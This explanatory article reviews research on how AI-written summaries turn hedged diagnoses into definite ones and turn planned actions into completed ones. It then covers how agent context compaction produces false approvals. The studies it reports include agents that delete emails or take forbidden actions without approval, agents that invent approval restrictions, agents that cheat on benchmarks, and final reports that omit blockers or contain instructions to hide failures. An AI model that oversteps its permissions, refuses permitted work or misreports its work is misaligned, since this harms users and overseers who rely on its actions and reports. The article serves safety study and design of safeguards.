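In a medical record, the status of a diagnosis or test often determines what staff do next. "Rule out pneumonia" is a request to test for pneumonia, not a diagnosis. If a summary records it as a diagnosis, the patient may get antibiotics for an infection nobody has confirmed. If a summary records a planned scan as done, the scan may never happen, because the next doctor will see no reason to book it.

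The 2010 i2b2 challenge tested whether programs could tell possible and hypothetical problems from real ones in hospital notes. *Possible or Definite?* (Hongbo Du, Zixin Lu and Jiaming Qu, June 2026) tests whether language models preserve such distinctions when they rewrite the notes.

### Testing models on hedged diagnoses

Du and colleagues collected 1,200 documents of six kinds, including radiology findings, discharge diagnoses and pathology reports. A program searched them for cues such as "possible" or "no evidence of" and paired each cue with its target, the condition it applies to ("pneumonia" in "possible pneumonia"). The program followed fixed rules because the researchers didn't want language models to write the answers to a test of language models. It found 9,184 pairs at five levels.

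| Level | Typical cue | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no evidence of" | 3,233 |
| Probable | "likely" | 2,147 |
| Possible | "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Undetermined | "unclear" | 467 |
| Only something to check for | "rule out" | 706 |

Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B) then rewrote every document as a short handover summary for the next clinician and as a plain-language version for the patient. Each model did both tasks with a basic prompt and with a "guarded" one, which added instructions to use only information from the source and not to turn hedged statements into definite ones.

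The main results depend on three rates:

- target retained rate = pairs whose condition appears in the output / all pairs
- uncertainty retained rate = pairs that keep their level / pairs whose condition appears in the output
- certainty assertion rate = pairs that lose their cue and become definite statements / pairs whose condition appears in the output

The table shows how the second and third rates changed from the basic prompt to the guarded one.

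| Model and task | Kept their level | Became definite |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 43.3% → 62.5% | 41.9% → 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 45.6% → 62.5% | 38.1% → 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, summary | 44.4% → 56.2% | 37.9% → 29.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, patient version | 33.6% → 43.4% | 45.0% → 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, patient version | 39.0% → 46.1% | 42.7% → 37.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, patient version | 37.8% → 47.7% | 42.8% → 34.4% |

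With the basic prompt, the models kept the original level of certainty for fewer than half of the conditions they mentioned. Most errors removed the doubt completely. Smaller shifts towards certainty, such as from "possible" to "probable", affected at most 6.1% of the retained pairs, and shifts towards greater doubt affected at most 2.2%.

### What happens to 100 findings

These percentages leave out the conditions that a model didn't mention. Suppose that Gemini 2.5 Flash summarizes documents containing 100 of the pairs. At the published rates, this is what would happen to them:

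| Outcome | Basic prompt | Guarded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 50 | 38 |
| Kept at the same level | 23 | 39 |
| Became definite | 19 | 15 |
| Moved part of the way towards certainty | 2 | 2 |
| Became more doubtful | 1 | 1 |
| Not covered by the published categories | 5 | 5 |

Leaving out 50 conditions may be reasonable, because a handover summary should be short and the next doctor may not need a list of the conditions the patient doesn't have.

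The guarded prompt looks less effective in this table than in the percentages. The share of retained conditions stated as definite fell from 38% to 24%, but the number fell only from 19 to 15, because the guarded summaries mentioned more conditions. In Claude Haiku 4.5's versions for patients, the number stayed at about 15 per 100. Patients reading these would have seen about as many unjustified definite statements as before, along with more statements that had the right level of certainty.

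It is also unclear which part of the guarded prompt helped. Besides the instruction about hedges, the prompt included an instruction to preserve the original meaning and level of detail "as closely as possible". That may have led the models to copy more of the source, which would preserve many hedges even without the instruction about them.

In Gemini's summaries, the guarded prompt raised the share of conditions at the right level by 17 percentage points. But BERTScore, which measures similarity to the source, rose only from 84.7 to 86.5.

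### Recognizing doubt and preserving it

To test whether the models misunderstood the cues, Du and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 short extracts, 100 from each level, with definitions of the levels. It chose the right level for 78.4% of them. They infer that failure to recognize the cues is not the main problem, and suggest that the model prioritizes short, fluent writing over preserving doubt.

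Other results support this. In the classification test, Gemini did worst on "possible", which is easy to confuse with "probable". Confusing neighbouring levels would produce small shifts, but these were rare in the summaries. The guarded prompt also helped even though it didn't explain what the cues meant, so the model must already have had some ability to recognize them.

However, none of the classification test's five levels was "definitely present", so Gemini could not make the mistake that was most common in its summaries. The prompt also told it to look for the cue, in an extract much shorter than most of the documents. A fairer test would add that level and use whole documents. The 78.4% doesn't prove the inference, though it is plausible and resembles the finding that open models register "not" but often give more weight to a familiar answer.

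### Why the percentages are uncertain

Two reviewers with medical backgrounds checked 891 of the pairs and found 82% correct. If that rate applies to the whole collection, about 1,650 pairs are wrong. A model can't preserve a level that the source never expressed, so these mistakes probably make the models look worse than they are. The published lists of cues also overlap, with "possible" and "could be" appearing both under "possible" and under conditions that are only something to check for.

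A larger problem is that 35% of the pairs are clear negations, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", which express no uncertainty. The researchers don't give separate results for them. Suppose that negations also made up 35% of the conditions in Gemini's basic summaries, which scored 45.6% overall. If Gemini preserved all the negations, it preserved only about 16% of the uncertain conditions. If the scoring counted none of the negations as preserved, the rate for uncertain conditions would be about 70%.

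The second possibility is plausible. The paper explains how a program searched the output for each condition, but not how it determined the level of the surrounding words. If it used the same lists of cues, it could have counted "You do not have pneumonia" as a definite statement that the patient has pneumonia, because the nine cues for absence include "no" and "denies" but not "not". Such sentences are common in plain language, which might partly explain why the patient versions scored lower.

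Comparisons between the two prompts are more reliable than the percentages, since both prompts were tested with the same labels and scoring. But if the guarded prompt led the models to copy more from the source, a word-matching program would tend to score that prompt higher. All three models date from 2025, and none was its developer's most capable. No known results cover the frontier models of late 2026.

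### Why another study found an error rate of 1.47%

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) found far fewer errors. They worked for Tortus AI, which develops AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. In 18 experiments, they tested different prompts and procedures, mostly using GPT-4 and transcripts of mock consultations with general practitioners (GPs).

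The experiments produced 450 notes with 12,999 sentences. Two doctors compared each sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They found 191 sentences (1.47%) that the transcript didn't support. Of these, 84 were "major", meaning they could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

Negation errors, in which the note contradicted a relevant fact, accounted for 56 of the 191 errors, or about 30%. Asgari and colleagues consider these the most concerning type, because a later reader can't tell whether the note or the conflicting information is right. The study had no separate category for planned actions recorded as done, so a reviewer who found one would probably have called it a fabrication, the largest category, with 82 errors.

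About 20% of the unsupported sentences were in the plan section, which tells colleagues and patients what to do next. The article states that negation errors "mostly appeared" there and that fabrications "primarily" did. If both phrases meant more than half, the plan would contain at least 71 of the 191 errors (37%), so they probably mean only that these errors were more common in the plan than in any other section.

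The 1.47% rate is compatible with the finding that models made about 40% of conditions definite, because the two rates have different denominators. Asgari and colleagues divided by every sentence in the notes, most of which contained no hedge. Du and colleagues divided only by negated or uncertain conditions that reached the output. If 100 notes of 29 sentences each contain 100 uncertain diagnoses in total, and a model makes 40 of them definite, the error rate is 40% of the uncertain diagnoses but only 1.4% of the 2,900 sentences.

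This shows that the two results are compatible, but it doesn't show that the systems were equally good. GPT-4 summarized conversations instead of written records, and a doctor who checks a note may accept "pneumonia" where the speaker said "probably pneumonia". According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such research, published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Any rate in that range is hard to interpret without its denominator.

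A rate per note is more useful to a doctor who has to sign the notes. The Tortus experiments averaged about one major error for every five notes, but that average combines good procedures with bad ones. One experiment, in which GPT-4 listed the facts in the transcript before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 errors in only 25 notes.

One of the best prompts told GPT-4 to list the patient's problems, mark each as active, suspected, confirmed, past or unknown, and include all important negations. Compared with an earlier prompt, major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. The fall from 4 to 1 could be chance, and the prompts also differed in other ways. Still, a list with a "suspected" label makes doubt easier to record than a bare list of diagnoses does.

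In another of the experiments, clinicians wrote the notes themselves, and their notes had slightly more unsupported statements than GPT-4's but fewer omissions. However, the American College of Physicians' *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports on an evaluation in which AI scribes' notes were consistently worse than clinicians', especially in thoroughness, organization and usefulness.

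### Old findings presented as current

A hospital record describes a patient at different times, so a summary can be wrong even if every statement in it was once true. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* (Nakano and Imura, 2026) examines this problem at a 290-bed hospital in Kyoto, where an AI service drafted discharge summaries from patients' records and therapists corrected them before use.

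Nakano and Imura, both physical therapists, checked 11 drafts against the records, using the error types from the Tortus study. Nine drafts had at least one error, and the drafts contained 19 hallucinations in all. Twelve were "contextual", which in this study typically meant that the draft presented an earlier test result or level of assistance as the current one. Five of the twelve were serious enough to affect the patient's care.

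Suppose a patient's record from 2 May reads "needs two people to help her stand" and one from 20 May reads "stands without help". If a summary gives the earlier entry as her condition on leaving hospital, her family could arrange care she doesn't need. If the dates were reversed, she might go home without help she needs. To catch these errors, a checking program would have to look for later entries as well as a supporting sentence, as it would for old news presented as current.

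None of the 19 errors was a negation error, whereas nearly a third of those in the Tortus study were. The samples are small, but such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. One possible reason is that the Japanese system worked from written records, while GPT-4 worked from conversations in which people interrupt and correct themselves.

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how AI scribes work, lists the "preservation of an earlier statement after later correction" among their typical faults. If a patient says, "I finished the tablets. No, sorry, I stopped on Tuesday," a note that records only the first sentence would wrongly report the course of treatment as complete.

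The Kyoto system saved time even though a high share of its drafts contained errors. The median time to complete a summary fell from 23 minutes to 10, including the time therapists spent checking and correcting the draft. However, the therapists timed themselves, and the comparison covers only 38 summaries.

### Planned actions recorded as done

The American Medical Association's *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day* describes an error at the Permanente Medical Group, a large American organization of doctors. A physician mentioned scheduling a prostate examination, and the AI scribe recorded that the examination had been performed. The group's doctors found that most notes were accurate and only a tiny percentage contained invented information.

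*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) found comparable errors in summaries of written notes. GPT-4 summarized the notes from 100 visits to an emergency department in San Francisco. In one case, a doctor had prescribed acetaminophen (paracetamol) but the patient never received it, and the summary got this wrong. Two other summaries gave an interim plan as the final one. One listed waiting for test results and psychiatric advice when the doctors had already decided the patient could safely go home.

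These three cases are among only 10 inaccuracies that reviewers found in GPT-4's summaries. Statements with no basis in the notes were more common, appearing in 42% of the summaries. Eleven of these statements described follow-up appointments with specialists that nobody had arranged. An invented appointment has much the same effect as a planned one recorded as booked, because the next doctor may assume that somebody else will see the patient.

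Scribes can also change what patients say they have done. In interviews for *Can the Administrative Loads of Physicians be Alleviated by AI-Facilitated Clinical Documentation?*, one physician said they had repeatedly seen a scribe change a patient's "I did not" to "did". Another had caught a scribe "writing down events that never actually happened".

Sometimes a summary gives a reason that depends on a test that hasn't been done yet. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated GP records, an AI summary gave "worsening control" as the reason a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication. The doctor had raised the dose because the patient was tolerating the drug, and the repeat blood test was still to come. Checking only whether the dose had been increased would miss this error, because it had.

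AI summaries can also present completed actions as still to be done. One of GPT-4's emergency summaries advised a patient to arrange specialist follow-up that was already scheduled. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a summary that listed a chemotherapy appointment as upcoming when the patient had already completed it, an error the paper calls "status confusion". A clinician who relied on that summary might not connect a new symptom with the treatment.

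Ahmad and colleagues used a language model as a judge, and it gave 23 of 103 summaries less than full marks for faithfulness. They don't report how many of these involved status confusion. In one of their examples, the judge wrongly marked a summary down for saying that a patient completed an assessment on "Nov 21st" instead of "Nov 21st, 2025".

No known study measures how often AI scribes record planned actions as done. The available figures cover errors of all kinds. *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* describes an audit in Ontario, Canada, that tested 20 approved scribes on two simulated consultations. Nine invented information about patients, and 12 recorded information incorrectly. Two consultations are too few to estimate how often any one product makes mistakes, but the results show that approval didn't guarantee accuracy.

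In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British GPs who use ambient AI tools, 44% reported finding errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About half of the users considered the errors insignificant or minor. In an outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen hallucinations, including some about investigations that nobody had discussed. Both surveys cover only the errors that staff noticed.

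### Evidence of harm to patients

No published case appears to link an injury to an AI summary that recorded a planned test or treatment as done. The closest evidence comes from older speech recognition software. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond human ears*, describe a case where the software wrote "no vascular flow" instead of "normal vascular flow", and the patient had an unnecessary procedure. In another case, an error about a tumour's location led to surgery on the wrong site. Both cases show that staff may act on a wrong word in a record even when the consequences are serious.

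Most individual errors are probably less dangerous. An emergency physician rated the potential harm of each error in GPT-4's emergency summaries on a scale from 0 to 7, where 7 meant potential for death. The average score was 0.57. Only three errors scored 4 or more, and none of these was a planned action recorded as done. The ratings are one doctor's estimates of possible harm and don't measure actual harm to patients.

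Lawsuits over AI scribes have begun, though not over injuries of this kind. A proposed class action in San Diego alleges that Sharp HealthCare used an AI scribe to record consultations without telling patients, and falsely documented that they had consented, as de Marco (2025) reports in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*. If the allegation is true, the records described consent that was never given, but that error could have come from a standard form as easily as from an AI summary.

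The lack of documented injuries is only weak evidence of safety, because few researchers have looked for them. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarization, only one of which analysed the risks to patients. This kind of error also makes the harm it causes hard to trace. If a note wrongly records a normal prostate examination and a doctor finds cancer two years later, the record will suggest that the cancer developed after the examination or that the examining doctor missed it.

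Hospitals could catch some of these errors by checking summaries against other records. A completed scan leaves images and a report, and a nurse who gives a drug normally records the dose. A program could flag any scan or drug that a summary describes as done or given but that has no matching record. This would have caught the acetaminophen error if the hospital's drug records were accurate. It wouldn't help with an examination by hand, such as the one in the Permanente case, which may leave no record except the note itself. The physician who was in the room would have to catch that error before signing the note.

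## 2026: agents that act on their own summaries

A doctor can correct a draft note before signing it, but when an AI agent summarizes its own work, often only the agent reads the summary before acting on it. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as email or a payment system. A long task can produce more text than fits in the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. The usual solution is compaction, which replaces the agent's working history with a shorter text, typically a summary the model writes.

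### How "awaiting approval" becomes "approved"

Suppose the village hall's secretary asks an agent to replace the boiler, and adds that the treasurer has to approve the order first.

1. The agent collects three quotes, picks one for £2,400 and emails it to the treasurer. Its history now includes the line "Boiler order: awaiting approval".
2. While it waits, the agent works through the rest of the secretary's list, reading manuals and old invoices until its context window is nearly full.
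3. The software that runs the agent tells the model to summarize what the user asked for, what it has done and what remains.
4. The model writes, "The treasurer must approve the boiler order. Quote for £2,400 approved. Next step: place the order."
5. The software removes the history and restarts the model with only its standing instructions and the summary.
6. The agent finds an approval in its notes and orders the boiler.
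7. An hour later, the treasurer replies that the hall can't afford it.

This is a record-keeping error. The agent followed the secretary's rule at step 6, but the summary had already recorded the requested approval as given.

A lost instruction can have the same result. Suppose the summary had read, "Chose the £2,400 quote. Next step: place the order." It omits the rule about the treasurer, so the agent would probably order the boiler even though the summary contains no false approval. Reminding the agent of the rule could prevent that order, but it wouldn't help with the first summary, which already includes the rule and wrongly records that the treasurer has approved.

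### False approvals in handoff summaries

In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) looked for false approvals in summaries that agents wrote for themselves. The agents did made-up office tasks, such as updating customer records, publishing reports and changing software settings. For each task, a hidden ledger listed which actions were allowed, which were forbidden and which needed approval, so a program could check whether the agent had permission for what it did.

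False approvals were rare. In one set of new tasks, they appeared in 1 of 1,044 summaries by Qwen3-8B and 14 of 1,094 by gpt-oss-20b, both small open models. These counts are probably too low, because two AI readers checked only the summaries that a simple program had flagged, and human readers who checked a sample found more errors than the AI readers did.

Of 42 false approvals on new tasks, 18 followed an approval that someone had withdrawn. Another 21 followed a remark by someone with no authority to approve anything, such as "cron tweaks don't need approval" (cron runs scheduled jobs). Pending requests also became approvals. In the tasks Chu used to develop the study, eight of nine false approvals came either from pending requests or from stretching permission to delete one record to cover others.

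Withdrawn approvals are hard to catch because a summary can correctly report the original approval. In one task, Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder and withdrew his approval two steps later. The agent's summary read, "Ben Mehta approved but added a condition". He had approved, so a checker would have to look for later entries to find the withdrawal.

To test whether the false approvals affected what agents did, Chu reran each task from the moment of compaction, four times with each version of the agent's notes. One version replaced the false approval with neutral filler, such as "Routine notes from the earlier reading are kept in the usual format." Another replaced the same number of other sentences, in case any edit would change the agent's behaviour.

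| What the agent received | Runs with an unauthorized action (of 120) |
|---|---|
| Original summary | 24 |
| False approval replaced with filler | 7 |
| Other sentences replaced with filler | 25 |
| Full history, with no summary | 0 |

The false approvals therefore probably caused most of the unauthorized actions. However, Chu combined two sets of runs after seeing the results, and neither set showed a statistically significant effect on its own. In a later set, the filler reduced unauthorized actions only from 17 to 11 in 48 runs, and agents with the full history still took 4. All the improvement in the combined sets came from gpt-oss-20b, on four kinds of task.

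Two larger open models also wrote a total of 12 false approvals, but none led to an unauthorized action. Eleven of the 12 came from a task on which gpt-oss-20b seldom acted either, so this isn't strong evidence that larger models are safer. Chu didn't test any frontier models. The agents never saw the user's original request again after compaction, which may have given the summary more influence than it has in commercial products.

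Agents invented restrictions more often than approvals. In the same set of new tasks, Qwen3-8B wrongly required approval for an action it was free to take, or wrongly ruled the action out, in 1.2% of its summaries, and gpt-oss-20b did so in 2.4%. Many of these errors may have come from a vague line in the standing instructions, "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with a sentence limiting the approval requirement to actions named in the rules or the user's request, the rate of invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% in another test on new tasks. Agents still asked for required approvals about as often, and the number of unauthorized actions did not change significantly.

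### When a memory keeps changing

Some agents keep a lasting memory that they update as new information arrives, instead of summarizing only when the context window fills. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) studies how permissions change in such memories. In its tests, one model reads an organization's messages and maintains the memory. A second model receives only the memory and a request, and decides whether to carry out the request.

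In one example, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, an entry in the purchasing system lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The entry doesn't grant permission, but the first model adds refreshments to what the buyer may order. When someone requests $6,000 of reception refreshments, the second model places the order.

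The rate of unauthorized actions caused by false records is the product of two rates:

share of forbidden requests that the memory shows as allowed × share of those requests that the agent carries out

The first rate reached 45.4% in the worst case, and the second was 99.0% across the trials that measured it, so in that case about 45% of forbidden requests would go through because of a false record. When Cerruti and colleagues replaced the faulty memories with correct ones and repeated the requests, the agents took an unauthorized action in only 1 of 390 trials.

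Some of that contrast arises because the researchers used only models that had already made no mistakes when given correct memories, so good behaviour after the repair was likely. But the agents acted consistently with the records they had, and only the memory changed between the two sets of trials, so the false records clearly caused the unauthorized actions.

Chu's agents acted without permission in only a fifth of runs with a false approval, compared with 99.0% in Cerruti and colleagues' study. This is probably because Cerruti and colleagues' agents were asked directly to take the action that the memory showed as allowed, while Chu's were partway through a longer task and could take other steps, such as asking for confirmation.

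False records arose in two main ways. In the purchasing and finance tasks, the model usually treated someone's restatement of an old or incorrect permission as a new decision. In the cybersecurity tasks, it more often responded to a real change, such as a withdrawn permission, with an update that the software couldn't store, so the old permission stayed in memory.

An agent's log of its own actions can also mislead it. When the researchers added these logs to the messages, the models created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own entries, compared with 4 when the added entries had no content. In many of the resulting errors, the model read a refusal, an order or, as in the boiler example, a referral to a superior as permission. After three rounds, agents carried out 14.3 percentage points fewer permitted requests than the comparison group, a larger effect than the rise in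 unauthorized actions, which was less than three points.

### The inbox experiment

Cerruti and colleagues mention a February 2026 incident in which an email agent lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting. It deleted more than 200 messages that the owner had only asked it to review. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They asked the agent to suggest emails to delete and added, "don't act until I tell you to."

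Once the history passed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the software compacted it. The agent then received a short message such as "continue", which didn't authorize any deletions. It had deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Agents deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary had lost the instruction (37%). When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

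The reminder may have fallen short because some summaries had also changed the task. In the session that the researchers illustrate, the user had asked the agent only to suggest deletions, but the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten. In this session, an instruction was lost and the deletions changed from suggestions to assigned work.

Instructions can also disappear gradually when an agent compacts its history several times. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) placed 20 project rules, such as "Never use Redis for caching", in a long simulated conversation. On average, 91% of the rules survived one round of compaction, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. The model kept working without any sign that rules were missing.

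### An investigation recorded as finished

A summary can also present an unfinished investigation as one that reached a conclusion. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) gives an example from the records of a coding agent. A user had complained that text copied from a program called Pi contained unwanted line breaks. The agent worked out that it could fix this by intercepting Pi's copy function. It had not yet built anything when compaction removed its reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before answering. Afterwards it told the user that no such fix was possible.

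The researchers restarted the session many times from just before the compaction, changing only what the agent received afterwards. They counted a run as staying on course if the agent built the kind of fix it had already chosen.

| What the agent received | Runs that stayed on course |
|---|---|
| Full history, with no compaction | 15 of 15 |
| All user messages and the agent's visible text, word for word, with a tool for searching the old history | 24 of 35 |
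| A shortened record of mostly recent work, with a more limited search tool | 12 of 35 |
| A summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |

The model that wrote the summaries could not see the agent's earlier reasoning, the only place where the decision appeared. The visible record did not settle whether the fix would work, but the model stated flatly in 26 of the 35 summaries that an extension could not do it.

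Some agents then treated this conclusion as their own finding. One wrote, "I confirmed earlier there's no public API", though the claim came from the summary. Agents often knew they were working from a summary, and 12 of the 35 checked other claims in it, almost always ones about stray spaces, which a quick test could settle.

The false conclusions don't fully explain why agents changed course. With Qwen3.8-27B, the open model in the table, a summary's stance on the fix had no clear link to what the agent did next, and several agents stayed on course despite strongly negative summaries. The pattern was stronger with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. All 20 of its summaries described the earlier work as a finished investigation, and none of the 20 runs stayed on course. With a word-for-word record, 14 of 20 runs stayed on course, even though their search tool could not reach the earlier reasoning.

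All these runs restart the same session, so the percentages may not apply to other tasks. Woolford and Suzuki also designed the word-for-word method that did best, though they registered their main tests in advance and used scorers who didn't know which method each run used.

### What benchmark scores can miss

Compaction often does little harm to an agent's performance on standard tests. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long jobs such as rebuilding a program from scratch or reproducing a research paper. They varied the context length that triggered compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. At the 160,000-token setting, the OpenAI models compacted their histories 15 to 28 times per run on average.

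GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, was more sensitive to when compaction happened. On the research papers, it scored 0.38 with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 with later compaction. Compaction may hurt performance less as models improve, since newer models may write better summaries or recover more easily from bad ones.

But these scores measure the finished work, and much of an agent's progress is in files that it can reread after compaction. It can't reread rules that appeared only in the conversation. In the program-building tasks, the first summary omitted an average of about one of the three rules against cheating, and the tenth omitted about two. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, compared with 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The lost rules don't explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

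In 44 real coding sessions, summaries kept 81% of users' requirements. They lost about 6% of descriptions of what to build, but about 36% of instructions on how to work and 37% of instructions on what to leave alone. An instruction like "Don't order anything before the treasurer approves" is closer to the last two kinds.

Scoring agents on finished work probably wouldn't reveal a false approval. The tests ran without user input, so nobody could give or withdraw permission partway through. If a test checked only whether the hall had a new boiler on order, the agent that ordered it without approval would pass, and one still waiting for the treasurer's approval would fail.

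These tests are better at revealing some other changes of status. If a summary wrongly records that a program works, the agent can run the program again, and a failure will lower the agent's score. The agent can't check an approval this way unless a record of it remains outside the summary. To measure false approvals, a benchmark would need to include tasks in which somebody refuses, delays or withdraws permission, and to count unauthorized actions separately.

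### Final reports that leave out what went wrong

An agent usually finishes by writing another summary of its work, this time for the user. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the two new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests.

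Suppose the secretary asks for the hall's annual accounts, but the bank statement for May is missing. The agent adds up the other eleven months and reports, "I have totalled the statements and prepared the accounts." It did both, but the secretary will assume the accounts cover the whole year. Because no sentence in the report is plainly false, a checker would have to compare it with the secretary's request as well as with what the agent did.

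OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", but an omission alone doesn't prove that a model was trying to deceive anyone. It could also come from the tendency to treat unfinished actions as finished, or from training that rewarded reports of success.

Compaction could cause the same omission. If the agent's summary doesn't mention the missing statement, the agent may have no way of knowing about it when it writes the final report. Summaries can also make the problem worse directly, by including instructions to hide failures or to invent missing data without saying so. Chu cites a report in which OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's compaction summaries and 0.27% of another's during reinforcement learning. OpenAI said that better grading lowered the rate in later training.

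Final reports would be easier to check if agents had to list every item the user requested, mark each as done, partly done or not done, and link to the evidence. For the accounts, the report could have a line for each month with its bank statement attached. The user would then see the gap in May. Someone who reads only "the accounts are ready" has as little reason to look further as someone reading a news alert.

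### Keeping the original words

One remedy for errors in compaction is to select parts of the history and keep them word for word. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this without having a model write anything. It always keeps the user's messages and the latest change to each file, then adds other passages that the model has relied on or that seem relevant to the user's new request. On one set of coding tasks, it roughly halved the history the model had to read at each step, with comparable task quality.

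This would protect the secretary's instruction about the treasurer. It might not protect the record of whether the treasurer has approved, because the treasurer's reply would reach the agent through its email tool, not as a message from the user. The program could keep an email reading "approved" and drop a later one that withdraws the approval.

OpenAI announced an experimental feature for GPT-6 Astra in Codex that lets the model search earlier messages and tool outputs for requirements and test results missing from its notes. This helps only if the agent searches for what is missing. In Woolford and Suzuki's word-for-word runs, only 8 of 37 searches were about earlier decisions or designs. When the researchers removed the text that explained what compaction had deleted and how to treat what remained, none of the 37 searches were. An agent has even less reason to search the history when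 its notes already read "approved."

### Separate fields for status

Another remedy is to move an action's status out of the prose and into a fixed field, such as "Boiler order: awaiting approval from treasurer, requested 3 June". Cerruti and colleagues compared free-text memories with structured ones. The table gives averages over their three kinds of task.

| How the model kept the memory | Forbidden requests carried out | Permitted requests carried out |
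|---|---|---|
| Free text, written once from the full history | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Free text, updated step by step | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Structured records, written once from the full history | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Structured records, updated step by step | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Structured records with a notes field, updated step by step | 14.7% | 93.3% |
| Structured records, rebuilt from the full history every three updates | 4.3% | 96.0% |

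Structured records did worst when the model updated them step by step, possibly because a list of permitted purchases has no place for a comment like "the purchasing system also lists refreshments, but nobody has approved them", so the model must either include refreshments or leave them out. Adding a notes field nearly halved the average error rate, which fits this explanation, but it made the cybersecurity results worse.

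How often the model reread the original messages mattered more than the format. A model that updates its memory works from only the previous version and the newest messages, so it carries old mistakes forward. Rebuilding the memory from the full history corrected many of these mistakes but didn't prevent new ones, and the model had to read up to three times as much text. In one small test, agents carried out 2.5% of forbidden requests when the last rebuild came after the misleading messages, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

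Chu tested a compaction prompt with a heading for approvals, where the model had to state what it had requested and the exact answer. False approvals appeared in 3 of 470 summaries, compared with 8 of 3,783 with the ordinary prompt. These results don't suggest that the heading helped, although the numbers are too small for a firm comparison.

Separate storage works better for standing instructions, which change less often than approvals. Wang and colleagues built a tool that picks out a user's instructions, stores them apart from the summary and adds them back after compaction. It kept more than 90% of the instructions the researchers had inserted into test conversations, while ordinary compaction methods kept 17% on average. It would have helped in the inbox experiment, but it isn't designed to track whether the treasurer has replied.

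### Checking against the log

A program can also compare an agent's notes with a log that the agent can't rewrite. Cerruti and colleagues tested a filter that deleted any permission whose cited sources included someone without the authority to grant it. With the filter, agents carried out fewer forbidden requests (7.3%, down from 23.5%) but also fewer permitted ones (53.2%, down from 93.1%), because it deleted many valid permissions whose records also cited a coworker without that authority.

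In another test, the model only listed what had changed in each batch of messages, and ordinary software worked out the current permissions from those lists. Unauthorized actions fell from 23.4% to 9.3%, but the share of permitted requests that the agent carried out also fell, from 93.0% to 68.6%. The software applied the changes correctly, but the model sometimes failed to list one. The agent then refused legitimate work if the missing change was a new permission, or kept following the old permission if it was a withdrawal.

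The check also has to remove the false statement. In one of Chu's experiments, agents with a planted false approval took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. Adding the correct permissions to the end of the summary reduced this only to 42, while replacing the false sentence with filler reduced it to 1. A correction at the end of the notes may therefore do little good if the word "approved" still appears earlier in them.

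A stricter arrangement would make the ordering tool check the log itself and refuse any order without a current approval. If the agent's notes wrongly recorded an approval, the tool would still refuse to order the boiler. This would suit organizations that record approvals in a form software can read, for example by having the treasurer press a button. If the treasurer instead emails "Should be fine, let me just check the balance", a person or program still has to decide whether that is an approval, and a model that mistook it for one would enter a false approval in the log.
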